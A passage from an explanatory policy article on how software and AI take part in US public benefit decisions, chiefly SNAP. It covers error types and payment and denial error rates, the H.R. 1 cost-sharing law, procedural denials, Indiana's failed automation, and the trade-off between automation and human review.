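# AI in public benefit claims: error costs, accuracy and human review

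## How a benefit claim is decided and where software takes part

Public benefits are payments or services that a government provides to people who meet conditions set by law, such as a low income, a lost job, a disability or past military service. For each applicant, an agency must determine whether the person meets the conditions and how much it owes them. Agencies have long used computers to do the arithmetic and look up records. Newer software also reads pay stubs, estimates which cases are likely to contain a mistake, flags figures that do not match, and in a few places finishes a case before any staff member has looked at it.

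People who run, study and challenge these systems disagree about how much to leave to software. Some would automate more because staff are slow and also make mistakes. Others want a person to make every *adverse decision*, meaning a decision to refuse, cut or end a benefit or demand money back. A third group doubts that a person checking a screen catches many errors, and would put the effort into auditing the whole system. Which group is right depends partly on what happens between an application and a payment.

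The running example is the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps about 36 million Americans buy food. The Food and Nutrition Service, part of the US Department of Agriculture (USDA), oversees the state agencies that run SNAP under federal rules.

### Application and identity

Under the rules in the eCFR, the federal government's online code of regulations, a person can apply for SNAP by filing a form with just a name, an address and a signature. The state must get benefits to an eligible household within 30 days of the filing date. The deadline is seven days for the poorest households, for example those with less than $150 in monthly gross income and no more than $100 in cash and savings.

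Software at this stage mostly does clerical work. *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a Food and Nutrition Service memo to state agencies, describes chatbots that answer general questions and "bots" that carry out fixed, rule-based steps in an existing computer system. One bot in New Mexico registers an application if the claimant (the person applying for or receiving the benefit) is already in the system, and leaves all other applications to staff. Such a bot takes in structured data and creates a new record or a task for a worker. It tends to fail on input that its programmers did not foresee. For example, a changed surname could leave one person with two records.

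The agency must also confirm who is applying. It has to accept any document that reasonably establishes identity, such as a driver's licence or a wage stub, and may not insist on a birth certificate. The state checks Social Security numbers with the Social Security Administration, but it may not delay an otherwise eligible household's benefits just to wait for the result.

### Matching records

Next the agency compares the household's statements with other agencies' records. Data-matching software takes in identifying details, searches wage, tax and benefit records, and lists matches and mismatches. Federal rules set how far a state may rely on each kind of record. If the Social Security Administration reports that it pays someone a pension, the state can act on that immediately unless it has reason to doubt the record. Wage records and tax data on unearned income are treated as less reliable,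 so before a state refuses or cuts a benefit because of them, it generally has to verify how much money was involved, whether the household had access to it, and when.

The extra step makes sense given how matching usually goes wrong. A wage record can be accurate but describe a job that has since ended, and software can also attach one person's record to somebody else. If the state writes to the household about a mismatch and gets no reply within ten days, it sends a notice of adverse action, so an outdated record and an unopened letter are enough to put a benefit at risk.

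Texas has automated every step from match to notice, but only for SNAP recipients who live alone and are listed as dead. A bot compares SNAP cases with state vital statistics and Social Security data, and if the match is perfect, it updates the case so that the notice goes out. The memo describing this process mentions no worker. Most such matches are presumably right and harm nobody, but when one is wrong, the recipient is the person best placed to object.

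### The interview and the evidence

An eligibility worker must interview a member of the household, as USDA's *Regulatory Basis for Interviews* sets out. The worker has to "explore and resolve with the household unclear and incomplete information", not just read the form back. The household gets at least ten days to provide evidence, usually documents such as pay stubs, rent receipts and utility bills. If these are missing or insufficient, the worker can ask someone outside the household, often an employer or a landlord. If unverified information from elsewhere contradicts the household's account, the household must have a reasonable chance to resolve the discrepancy before the decision.

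Document-reading software converts a scan or photograph into text or filled-in fields. Kentucky uses optical character recognition, which turns an image of writing into text, to scan and upload claimants' papers. A worker then assigns them to a case. The software can misread a digit, but it can also correctly read a document that is itself misleading. The federal rules give the example of out-of-date pay stubs that do not reflect a household's real income. Better character recognition would not fix that second problem.

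Many claims never get past this stage. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance*, one in three applicants is denied for not completing the process rather than for being ineligible. A large share of denials therefore result from a missed interview or a missing document, without any finding about the household's income or circumstances. Checking the benefit calculation would not correct these denials.

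### The decision

Once the worker has entered the facts, such as household size, income and rent, the state's eligibility system applies its coded rules and produces a yes or no and a dollar amount. The same facts always give the same result. The weak point is the translation of policy into code. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code*, a report on using language models for that translation, describes policies spread over long PDFs on separate websites and quotes a state practitioner who called updating the code in older systems "a scramble". A mistake in the code affects every household it applies to, and the result looks normal to the worker.

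Sometimes nobody on the staff can check the software's logic. Arkansas used an algorithm to set hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health programme for people with low incomes. Kevin De Liban, the lawyer who successfully sued the state over the algorithm, told Axios (*States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs*) that for more than a year and a half no one employed by the state could explain how it worked.

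Language models work alongside the coded rules. They take a question or a case file and produce text, such as an answer about policy, a summary or a draft letter. Code for America, a civic technology nonprofit, is working with the AI company Anthropic to build the SNAP Policy Navigator, a language-model tool for answering caseworkers' questions from federal, state and county policy. StateScoop reported that the partners plan to extend the work to reviewing eligibility documents.

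Language models typically fail in two ways. The first is to give an answer that is on topic but leaves out a condition. When Digital Government Hub's researchers put SNAP and Medicaid questions to chatbots and a language model in 2024, the answers about who qualifies overall averaged 90% for relevance and 40% for completeness. Those models are now far out of date, so the scores are a poor guide to current ones, but this type of error still matters because a worker who doesn't already know the rule can't see that part of it is missing. The second is to answer too soon. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a paper on unemployment claims, points out that language models write fluently and confidently whether or not the evidence justifies it. When a claim lacks a key fact, the model should ask the claimant a question instead of drafting a decision, even if the decision would later turn out to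 be correct.

### A second look before payment

Some states add a *preauthorization review*, in which an experienced colleague checks the case after the caseworker's preliminary decision and before any money goes out. States don't have the resources to recheck every detail of every case, so they have to choose what to recheck. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) describes two ways to do this.

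A *risk score* comes from a statistical model trained on past cases that auditors have checked. The model in this study uses household size, income, deductions, shelter costs, the benefit as a share of the maximum, and the time since the household's last approval. It estimates the probability that the payment is wrong by more than a set tolerance ($56 in fiscal year 2024). The score does not show where the error is, so the reviewer knows only that the case resembles others with errors and must search for a problem that may not exist.

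An *AI flag* points to a specific possible discrepancy. In Chohlas-Wood's design, a language model goes through the file once the caseworker has finished. It compares the documents with what the caseworker typed, checks the calculation against written policy, and marks, for instance, a wage entry that disagrees with the pay stub. The reviewer then confirms the error or dismisses the flag. False flags cost reviewers time. Missed errors are harder to deal with, because some of them leave no trace in the file: if a claimant never mentioned a second job, there is nothing there to disagree with. A high risk score can at least hint at an omission like that. (Chohlas-Wood tests this design by simulation, with assumed accuracy rates, so the study shows what such a tool could do and not how well an existing one works.)

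### Notice, payment and what comes after

A household that the state finds ineligible should get a notice of denial within 30 days of applying. An eligible household should have a working payment card, a PIN and benefits in its account by the same deadline, according to guidance from the Food and Nutrition Service. Households that receive benefits have to renew them, and many also file periodic reports between renewals.

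In SNAP, those reports are the most visible case of *full automation*, in which a decision takes effect without any staff member looking at the case. In Illinois, Kentucky and New Mexico, software processes a periodic report automatically if the report is complete and shows no change; otherwise it creates a task for a worker. The software relies on the household's own statement, so if that statement is wrong, the wrong amount can continue. That failure is fairly mild, and much less serious than a false automated accusation. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*, a Newsweek article by Blake, describes MiDAS, a Michigan system for detecting unemployment fraud that wrongly accused about 40,000 people in its first two years. The state later reviewed 22,000 of the fraud findings and found that 93% did not involve fraud.

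Quality control takes place after payment. Every month, each state draws a random sample of households receiving SNAP, and auditors re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The results are used to calculate the state's payment error rate, which counts both overpayments and underpayments. The sample excludes families the state wrongly turned away, because they are not receiving SNAP. A separate measure covers refusals.

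The last step is the appeal, which starts only if the claimant asks for a fair hearing. Claimants can request one about any action in their case, according to USDA's *Your Rights*. For a local hearing, the Code of Federal Regulations (2025) requires the state to hold the hearing, reach a decision, and adjust the benefit within 45 days of the request.

### Unemployment and disability claims

An unemployment claim involves the former employer, who may give a different account of why the job ended. The Washington State Employment Security Department's *Unemployment eligibility for workers* explains that the state asks the employer why the job ended, allows at least two business days for a reply, and decides on the information it has if none arrives. Both sides receive the decision and either can appeal. The North Carolina Division of Employment Security's *Adjudication FAQs* also tell claimants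 that an employer may dispute their eligibility. Much of the work is therefore establishing what happened, and *Learning When Not to Decide* argues that this fact-finding, more than processing capacity, was the bottleneck when unemployment systems collapsed during the pandemic.

Disability claims require a medical judgement about whether an illness or injury limits a person enough to qualify. SNAP has special rules for disabled people but largely relies on others' judgement, usually through proof that the person already receives a disability benefit, or in some cases a doctor's statement. An agency that pays disability benefits has to weigh the medical evidence itself. If software extracts a diagnosis from a file, the agency still has to determine how far the condition limits that person.

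### Use in the United States in 2026

States are adopting AI quickly, largely because of money. From October 2027, states with a SNAP payment error rate of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves, which the federal government had always covered in full. States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reported in March that Michigan began using AI this year so it can review more SNAP cases. Nevada has bought a risk-scoring system, West Virginia expects to have the same one fully running by early 2027, and Florida's legislature has approved $4 million for machine learning. In unemployment insurance, Colorado has piloted tools to help the staff who decide claims, and New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to collect fuller information when a claim opens. Some states are also introducing chatbots for Medicaid questions.

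Blake reassures readers that, for now, AI use does not mean a computer automatically determines who receives SNAP. That seems fair for the tools the article covers. But the Texas bot and the no-change reports are automation too, even if the Food and Nutrition Service doesn't call simple rule-following bots AI. A household that receives a wrong notice has little reason to care whether the software behind it counts as AI.

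### What "a human decides" can mean

Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say their systems assist caseworkers. A Michigan spokesperson said "the eligibility specialist, not the technology, remains responsible for every eligibility decision". A specialist can be responsible for a decision without having checked it closely.

A caseworker who interviews the household, reads the pay stubs and consults a policy assistant about an odd rule is deciding with advice. In Georgia, workers handling certain renewals instead confirm a case that software has already prepared. When all documents are supplied electronically, the state's renewal bot fills in the information for these cases and marks mismatches with the existing record, and the worker reviews and certifies the case. Both workers make the final decision, but the second starts from a case that looks finished, and finding errors in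 it means redoing some of the work the bot was meant to save.

Preauthorization reviewers come later still and may see only part of a case. In one state's programme that Chohlas-Wood cites, experienced caseworkers spent under five minutes per case and checked only income. Quality control auditors investigate much more thoroughly, with fresh interviews and new evidence, but they check only a sample of cases, after benefits have been paid. A hearing officer can reverse a refusal only if the claimant appeals.

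It matters whether the reviewer sees the original documents or only the software's summary, has time to phone the claimant, and can change the outcome as easily as accept it. It also matters what happens to everything the software did not mark. In the version of Chohlas-Wood's design that combines risk scores with AI flags, reviewers check the flags in a flagged case and do not search it for other errors. That is probably a sensible use of limited time, but any error the software missed in that case goes through with the reviewer's approval.

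## The kinds of error and what each costs

A mistake that gets past the last reviewer can hurt the claimant, the taxpayer or both. An *overpayment* gives a household more than the rules allow, and an *underpayment* gives it less. Both count as *improper payments*, whether or not anyone intended them. A *wrongful denial* refuses or ends a benefit the claimant was entitled to. A *delay* is a decision or payment that comes after the deadline, even if it is otherwise correct. A *false fraud finding* is an agency's mistaken conclusion that a claimant deceived it.

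The federal government measures SNAP overpayments and underpayments in dollars and plans to start charging states for them. It measures wrongful denials less precisely and has no plan to charge states for those. States are adopting AI largely because of the planned charge, so by default they will probably use it to target the errors that cost them money.

### Who bears each error

Taxpayers bear the cost of an overpayment at first, but the household often has to repay it. FOX 5 NY's *USDA*, a television station's report on the programme's error figures, explains that when a state identifies an error, it must recoup what it overpaid or reimburse what it underpaid. A family can therefore end up in debt because a caseworker made a typing mistake. The state can in principle recover the money, but a household that has already spent it on groceries has to repay it from other funds.

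An underpaid household goes short from the start. The state can pay the difference later, but only if someone notices the error, and a late payment doesn't replace meals people skipped in the meantime.

A household that is wrongly denied loses the whole benefit and sometimes other aid tied to it. Children on SNAP qualify automatically for free school meals, for example, so a family that loses SNAP can lose those meals too. The claimant can appeal or apply again, but both take time, and someone who believes the refusal was right may do neither. Wrongful denials also create work for the agency. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities notes that putting a family back on SNAP takes significantly more staff effort than renewing its benefits would have.

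Delay is similar to a temporary wrongful denial. Even if the agency eventually pays everything it owes, the money arrives too late for the claimant to pay rent and other bills that were due in the meantime.

False fraud findings are the hardest errors to undo. In Michigan's unemployment system, the state demanded repayments of up to $187,000 and took money from wages, bank accounts and tax refunds, according to PBS's *How algorithms to root out welfare fraud often punish the poor*. The column links the financial stress to evictions, bankruptcies, divorces and suicide, very little of which a refund can reverse.

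### How SNAP measures payment errors

The *payment error rate* (PER) is the dollars overpaid plus the dollars underpaid, as a share of all benefits issued. Overpayments and underpayments do not cancel out. If a state pays one household $100 too much and another $100 too little, its total spending is right, but it has made $200 in errors.

In the monthly audits, states together review about 50,000 cases a year, and USDA re-reviews roughly half of them. Small errors don't count toward a state's error rate, though states must still report and correct them. USDA's memo *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP)* (2025) set the cut-off at $57 a month for fiscal year 2025 and $58 for 2026 (a federal fiscal year ends on September 30 of the year it is named after). Only errors above the cut-off count, unless the household was not eligible at all, in which case an error of any size counts.

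For fiscal 2025, USDA (2026) reported a national payment error rate of 10.62%, or $10.1 billion in improper payments, down slightly from 10.93% in fiscal 2024. The state-by-state table in USDA (2025) splits the 2024 rate into 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid, so overpayments made up about 85% of the measured error that year.

The 2024 rate is "not a measure of program fraud", according to the department's own press release (USDA, 2025). The rate counts deliberate lies, honest misunderstandings and caseworkers' slips in the same way, and it includes underpayments. CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026) reported that the administration describes the errors as fraud, waste and abuse. Anti-hunger advocates call that description misleading, and on fraud they are right.

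### How SNAP measures wrongful refusals

The *case and procedural error rate* (CAPER) covers the refusals, suspensions and terminations that the PER sample leaves out. The latest official figure, in USDA's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), is 43.81% for fiscal 2024. The *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* from North Carolina's health department (NCDHHS, 2026) gives 38.34% for fiscal 2025, but that figure is unofficial and uses the states' own reviews as of February 2026.

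A CAPER of 44% does not mean that 44% of refused households were eligible. As USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* explains, a case counts as an error if the decision was wrong, or if the notice was unclear or late, or if the state mishandled a step along the way. In fiscal 2023 the overall rate was 44.5%, but the decision itself was inaccurate in only 17% of cases. Notices were inaccurate in 18% and hard to understand in 15%, and 13% of the decisions came late. (One case can have several of these faults.)

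Even the 17% figure only approximates the share of refused households that should have received benefits. A state could give the wrong reason for refusing a household that was ineligible for another reason, which would make 17% too high. A state could also follow every rule in refusing a household that never completed an interview. That refusal would presumably count as accurate even if the household's income was low enough to qualify, which would make 17% too low. I don't think the published figures show which effect is larger.

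CAPER rose from 23% in fiscal 2016 to 45% in fiscal 2023, so states have got much worse at refusing people properly, whatever share of the people refused were eligible.

Rates from other programmes need the same care. The 93% error rate among the fraud findings that Michigan reviewed is closer to CAPER than to PER, because it measures how often an accusation was wrong, not how much money was paid incorrectly. An agency that accused very few people could get 93% of its accusations wrong and still have a low payment error rate.

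### The cost-sharing law

Starting in October 2027, H.R. 1, the budget law that Congress passed in July 2025, will charge states a share of their SNAP benefit costs based on their error rates. According to the state estimates in the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food Assistance*, a state will pay 5% if its error rate is at least 6% but below 8%, 10% if it is at least 8% but below 10%, and 15% if it is 10% or higher. In the first year, states can choose between their fiscal 2025 and fiscal 2026 rates.

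Grocery Dive reported that all but 10 states had fiscal 2025 error rates above the 6% threshold. The amount a state owes jumps when its rate enters a higher band. On its 2024 rate of 9.53%, Michigan would owe about $304 million a year. A rise of half a percentage point would move it into the next band and increase the bill to about $456 million. Kansas was 0.02 points below the same boundary.

Since auditors check only a sample, a state can cross a boundary by luck. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026), in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance*, find that states' bills will swing considerably from year to year by chance alone. Oddly, the worst-performing states, those with an error rate of 13.33% or more in fiscal 2025 or 2026, get an extra year or two before they have to pay.

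As of December 8, 2026, Congress has not delayed the charge, but it may do so soon. *Republicans Make Major SNAP Benefit Concession in Farm Bill Deal* (Higham, 2026) reports that on December 6 the leaders of the House and Senate agriculture committees unveiled a farm bill that would postpone the charge until fiscal 2030, which starts in October 2029. States want the extra time partly to update their technology. In Marketplace's *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026), Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute, a policy research group, says that many states run computer systems that are decades old, and that new tools need federal permission and staff training. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Turman (2026) opposes a delay in *States Are Working to Reduce SNAP Payment Errors*, arguing that it would let high-error states keep billing federal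 taxpayers for improper benefits.

A delay would relieve states' budgets more than it would change their incentives. Under the current timetable, states' fiscal 2030 bills depend on errors made in fiscal 2027, which began this October. Unless Congress also changes which year's errors determine the bills, states will still want lower error rates now.

### How refusing eligible people can improve the rate

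Good ways to lower a PER include better training and catching a mistyped wage before payment. A state can also lower it by losing the households whose benefits are hardest to calculate. Here is an invented example.

Suppose a state issues $300 a month in benefits to each of 1,000 households. For the 900 with steady incomes, errors make up 6% of benefits, or $16,200. For the other 100, whose wages change every week, errors make up 30%, or $9,000. The payment error rate (PER) is $25,200 divided by $300,000, or 8.4%. At that rate, the state must cover 10% of benefits, or $30,000 a month, from its own budget.

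Now the state requires people with changing wages to send in every pay stub. Half of those 100 households can't keep up and lose their benefits, although they are all still eligible. If the error rates stay the same for everyone else, errors fall to $20,700 and benefits to $285,000. The PER drops to 7.3%, and the state's share falls to 5%, or $14,250 a month. The state has more than halved its bill without calculating any benefit more accurately, and the 50 households have lost a total of $15,000 a month. CAPER might capture some of these losses, but the state's share does not depend on CAPER.

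A state's PER and CAPER can be far apart. In fiscal 2024, Utah had a PER of 5.74%, low enough that it owed nothing, and a CAPER of 67.15%. Massachusetts had a PER of 14.10% and a CAPER of 21.08%. These figures don't show that Utah keeps its payment errors down by refusing people, because CAPER includes many procedural faults. Nor is a trade-off between the two unavoidable, since South Dakota did well on both, with a PER of 3.28% and a CAPER of 7.07%. But the PER alone gives a badly misleading picture of how these states treat the people they turn away.

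The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, which campaigns against the cost shift, says some states have adopted procedures that reduce errors but add heavy paperwork. It points to Arizona, where the SNAP caseload fell 25% between July and November 2025. The number of children fell slightly more than the number of adults, which is hard to explain by the new adult work requirements alone. In a later post, *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026), the Center argues that many children, older people and disabled people are losing SNAP even though the law's eligibility restrictions ostensibly weren't aimed at them.

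AP (2026) reported in August that millions had lost SNAP, and attributed this to new work rules, stricter eligibility checks and administrative backlogs. I find it plausible that the cost-sharing law also contributed, but caseload figures can't separate these causes or show how many of the people who left were still eligible. The fiscal 2025 error rates don't help much either, because they mostly reflect how states operated before H.R. 1, according to APHSA (2026), the association of state human services agencies.

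### Procedural denials and the cost of delay

Jason Cook, Elizabeth Cox and Chloe East studied about a decade of one state's records and found, as noted earlier, that about one in three applicants is refused for not completing the process, known as a *procedural denial*. At renewal, 32% of cases ended in a procedural denial, even though those households had already qualified once. People with no earnings had similarly high rates, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities considers it very likely that they were still eligible.

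In Missouri, delays in reaching a call centre led to denied applications. Applicants had to call for an interview and complete it within 30 days of applying, but the lines were so congested that nearly half of all denials were for procedural reasons. Some plaintiffs in *Holmes v. Knodell* had called ten or twenty times without getting through, and a federal judge ruled that the state had violated applicants' right to due process.

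Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026), in *Due Process on Hold*, used data from the court documents to model the call centre as a queue. Callers abandoned 32% of the calls that reached the interview line. A SNAP applicant who hangs up still needs the interview and will probably ring again, so a long queue today adds to tomorrow's calls. The standard formula for staffing a call centre omits this effect because it assumes that people who hang up don't call back.

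If everyone who hung up kept calling until they got through, and each call had the same 32% chance of failing, 100 applicants would make about 147 calls (100 divided by 0.68). A state that planned for 100 calls would be badly short of staff. In practice, the failure rate would also rise as the queue grew. The model in *Due Process on Hold* includes this feedback and the later calls that interviews and renewals generate.

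Missouri had estimated that it needed at least 150 more staff. Daw and colleagues find that it could get the same improvement with fewer if it also changed how the system works, for example by shortening calls or having households renew less often. This result comes from a model, not a trial, but it matters for automation. Software that saves a few minutes per interview could cut waiting times by more than the shorter interviews alone would, because fewer people would hang up and call back. Software that sends out more requests for documents could lengthen waits, even if every request was justified.

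Experimental evidence also indicates that access problems exclude eligible people. *Due Process on Hold* describes a field experiment in Los Angeles by Giannella and colleagues that let applicants call for an interview when it suited them. Approvals rose by 6% and long-term participation by 2%. The eligibility rules stayed the same, so at least some of the people who would otherwise have been refused must have qualified. The paper also cites a study by Homonoff and Somerville, which found that more people lost their benefits, including some who were eligible, when renewal interviews were scheduled later and left less time to reschedule.

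### What happened in Indiana

The best measurement of how a badly automated intake system affects claimants comes from Indiana. In December 2006 the state gave IBM a ten-year, $1.3 billion contract to modernise how people applied for and renewed benefits. Previously, a local caseworker guided each family through the process in person. Under the new system people applied online or by phone, and caseworkers took tasks from a computerised queue, so a claimant spoke to someone different on every call. The state still made the final decisions on eligibility.

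Call centres were soon overwhelmed. Staff often treated mistakes on forms as a refusal to cooperate, and a single missing document could be enough for a denial. The notices never specified the mistake. By early 2009 nearly 283,000 documents had gone missing. Some call centre workers were so far behind that they recommended denying cases early to make their processing times look better, so speed can be a misleading measure of how well a system works.

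The rollout reached 59 of Indiana's 92 counties between October 2007 and May 2008 before the state halted it. Wu and Meyer (2023), in *Certification and Recertification in Welfare Programs*, used the counties it never reached as a comparison group. They linked records on nearly 3 million recipients to tax data, then compared how enrolment changed in the two sets of counties. This works if both would have followed the same path without IBM. SNAP enrolment in the two groups had moved in parallel for 18 years beforehand, through several recessions, which is about as reassuring as this kind of check gets. (They left out the two most populous counties, which were too different from the rest.)

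One year after automation, SNAP enrolment was 15% lower than in the comparison counties. Enrolment in Temporary Assistance for Needy Families (TANF), a cash programme for poor families with children, was 24% lower, and Medicaid enrolment was 4% lower. The differences between programmes seem to come mostly from how hard it was to stay enrolled. TANF recipients had to renew every six months and report every change in income, while Medicaid recipients typically renewed once a year. Among people who received all three benefits before the change, TANF enrolment fell by 11.5% over three years and Medicaid enrolment barely changed. Because these were the same people using the same call centres, differences in their ability to cope can't explain the gap.

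The automated system pushed needier people out of SNAP at renewal. People who left the program in the automated counties had incomes 7.9% lower over the previous three years, and a disability rate 5.1% higher, than people who left it elsewhere. At the application stage, the people who lost out seem to have been better off. New recipients in the automated counties were poorer than new recipients elsewhere, which suggests that better-off applicants gave up or failed to get through the process.

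Together, the two effects left the people who remained on SNAP slightly needier on average than before. I don't find this a very persuasive defence of the hassle, though it could be said to have helped direct benefits to those who needed them most. The law entitles everyone who meets the conditions, including those just below the income limit. Disabled and very poor people also lost benefits they already had, which the average doesn't show.

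Indiana ended the contract in December 2009 and moved eligibility work back to local offices. Four years later, Medicaid enrolment in the affected counties was still 2% lower than in the others. Wu and Meyer treat this as a sign of lasting damage, but the Medicaid effects are no longer statistically significant when they account for whole regions being automated together. The short-run falls in SNAP and TANF enrolment remain significant, but only at the looser 10% level.

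The study measures enrolment, so it doesn't show how many of the people who dropped off the rolls were eligible, or how many went hungry. Court filings describe some of the harm to individuals. One woman lost Medicaid, and then SNAP, after missing a renewal interview because she was in hospital with terminal cancer, although she had called to explain. A deaf claimant waited a long time for benefits because the system required a telephone interview.

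Indiana is also not a good test of today's AI, because the state changed several things at once, including who employed the staff, whether claimants had their own caseworker and how they sent in documents. Current software might well have lost fewer papers. But the harm came largely from the steps around the decision, and that lesson still applies.

### When a review is worth its cost

If errors are this costly, why not have a person check everything? The answer depends on how likely an error is, how good the reviewer is, and what the check costs. A review pays for itself when

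p × c × L > r

where p is the chance that the case contains an error, c is the chance that the reviewer corrects it, L is the loss if nobody does, and r is the cost of the review.

If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and spends ten minutes on a case, r is $6.67. If the reviewer corrects half of all errors and an uncorrected error costs $600, for instance $100 a month for six months, review saves more than it costs when p is above 6.67 / (0.5 × 600), or 2.2%. These inputs are illustrative and are meant to show what affects the result.

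The simple version leaves out three things. Losing food money can do more harm than the dollar amount suggests, for example if it leads to a missed rent payment. Holding a case for review delays it, including when there is nothing wrong with it. And reviewers sometimes overturn decisions that were right. If d is the cost of delay per case, f is the chance that a reviewer overturns a correct decision and M is the loss when that happens, the review pays when

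p × c × L > r + d + (1 − p) × f × M

which gives a threshold of p = (r + d + f × M) / (c × L + f × M). The table adds one complication at a time.

| What the calculation includes | Review pays if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| Basic case: $600 loss, half of errors corrected | 2.2% |
| Hardship doubles the loss to $1,200 | 1.1% |
| Delay also costs $5 for every case reviewed | 1.9% |
| Reviewers also overturn 1% of correct decisions, at $1,200 each | 3.9% |

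Wrongly reversing even 1% of correct decisions doubles the threshold in the last step, because most decisions are correct and each of them could be wrongly reversed.

The table unrealistically assigns the same losses to all errors. A wrong refusal costs an eligible household $600 and causes hardship, so L is $1,200. If the reviewer wrongly reverses a correct refusal, the state overpays $600 with no hardship. Assuming that a short wait for a refusal costs nothing, the threshold is 2.1%. For an approval, an uncorrected overpayment costs $600, while a mistaken reversal costs an eligible household $1,200. Review also delays money that people need. Together, these differences raise the threshold to 7.6%. With the same reviewer and the same ten minutes, it makes sense to check refusals at a much lower chance of error than approvals.

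For comparison, USDA found that 17% of adverse decisions were inaccurate in fiscal 2023. That is an imperfect stand-in for p, for the reasons above, but it is far over 2.1%. Ten minutes with the file might not be enough to fix a missed interview, since someone has to reach the claimant. If the reviewer spent 40 minutes, including a phone call, the threshold for refusals would still be only about 5.4%. The result would change if reviewers corrected very few errors, so c needs measuring and not assuming. (US courts weigh similar considerations, without the arithmetic, under the Supreme Court case *Mathews v. Eldridge*.)

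These figures count losses to everyone, but a state looking only at its own budget would get a different answer. Since October 2026 the federal government has paid 25% of states' administrative costs, down from 50%, so the state pays $5 of the $6.67 cost of each review. If it also has to cover 10% of benefits, correcting a $600 wrongful refusal costs it another $60. Reviewing refusals would therefore always lose the state money, however many of them are wrong. Reviewing approvals saves the state $60 for each $600 overpayment it stops, and it might also move the state into a lower cost-share band, which for a state like Michigan would be worth roughly $150 million a year.

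## The case for automating more decisions

When a reviewer spends ten minutes on a file that turns out to be correct, another claimant waits ten minutes longer. People who want agencies to automate more start from this trade-off. They add that staff already make many mistakes and decide similar cases differently, while software applies a rule the same way every time and leaves a record that an agency can test. Few of them want software to decide everything. In the proposal with the best evidence, software approves the claims that existing records confirm, and staff handle the rest.

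### Software against the staff an agency has

Law professor Cary Coglianese and Alicia Lai, then a judicial law clerk, point out in *Algorithm v. Algorithm* (2022) that officials also follow procedures of a kind, and that officials tire, forget things and have racial prejudices. They argue that anyone who objects that software is opaque or biased therefore has to show that it is worse than the people it would replace. In *Assessing Automated Administration* (2022), they tell public administrators that an automated system doesn't have to be perfect, "just better than the status quo". If people now wait hours on the phone, a flawed chatbot could still be an improvement.

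Whether software does better than staff depends on how much harm its errors do, as well as how many it makes. The illustrative losses used earlier were $600 for an overpayment and $1,200 for a wrongful refusal. If staff make 60 overpayments and 20 wrongful refusals in 1,000 cases, the losses total $60,000. Software that makes 10 overpayments and 50 wrongful refusals in the same number of cases has a lower error rate, 6% against 8%, but its losses total $66,000. Coglianese and Lai allow for this, as they would have an agency look separately at accuracy, speed, cost and the effects on the people concerned, and decide which matter most for the task.

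Their evidence that software can do better in such a comparison comes mostly from outside benefits. One study they cite estimated that an algorithm could reduce the jailing of defendants awaiting trial by up to 42% without increasing crime. Another found that algorithms could help water regulators identify far more violators. Both tasks involve predicting from past data, whereas much of the work on a benefit claim is finding out what happened and applying a rule to it. So these results are only weak evidence that software would do better than a caseworker.

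The comparison can also go against automation. Indiana's call centres and task queues were probably worse than the local caseworkers they replaced, and an agency that took the comparison seriously would have stopped sooner. A critic could also dispute the baseline. If staff make mistakes because the agency has left a third of its posts empty, software might do better than they do and still do worse than a full staff would. The usual reply is that administrators have to choose within the budget they have.

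### Different officials, different answers

Coglianese and Lai write that results in Social Security disability claims "differ markedly from one administrative official to another". In *Social Security Disability* (2018), Chamberlin, Tessin and colleagues at the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, studied this variation among the judges who hear disability appeals.

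Variation matters partly because it reveals errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose two judges receive cases at random from the same pool, and one approves 70% while the other approves 50%. If both had decided the whole pool, they would have disagreed on at least 20% of it. If each case has one right answer, one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so their error rates add up to at least 20% and average at least 10%.

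The calculation fails if the law allows either answer, though a claimant's income would still depend on which judge handled the case. Consistency also doesn't prove accuracy, since software that approved every claim would be perfectly consistent and often wrong.

Coglianese and Lai's stronger argument is that an agency can correct a mistake in shared code once, which may be easier than retraining a large staff. Ray and Sklar, two former senior officials at the Social Security Administration, suggested ways to structure disability policy so that adjudicators and judges understand it better and AI can help more with deciding cases.

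### What automation does for the cases that remain

Medicaid agencies will soon have many more eligibility decisions to make. H.R. 1 requires states to check every six months, instead of every twelve, whether adults covered by the Affordable Care Act's Medicaid expansion are still eligible. It also adds a work requirement. *Implementation of Medicaid Work Requirements* (McIntyre, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026), a review from Harvard's school of public health, reports that the average Medicaid agency had 17% of its posts vacant in 2023, and some had 30% to 40%.

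Suppose an agency has 1,000 renewals a month and enough staff to spend 20 minutes on each. If software can confirm 74% of them, the same staff have about 77 minutes for each of the other 260. That is enough time to phone someone, which could prevent many of the procedural denials described earlier. The remaining cases will be harder than average, though. The extra time also disappears if the agency cuts its staff in proportion.

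Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy of Stanford recommend roughly this division of labour. According to Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026), they would use AI to approve eligible people at scale and to read facts off pay stubs, and would send uncertain cases to staff. A record that fails to confirm eligibility would lead to further checks, never to a refusal. This would rule out the Texas bot that closes SNAP cases when records list the recipient as dead, and it fits the earlier arithmetic, which favoured checking refusals over approvals.

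### How Medicaid renews coverage from existing data

Federal rules already require states to try this in Medicaid. The method is called *ex parte* renewal, meaning renewal without asking the enrollee for anything. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, set out the steps in a letter to states, CMS's *Requirements to Conduct Medicaid and CHIP Renewal at the Individual Level* (2023):

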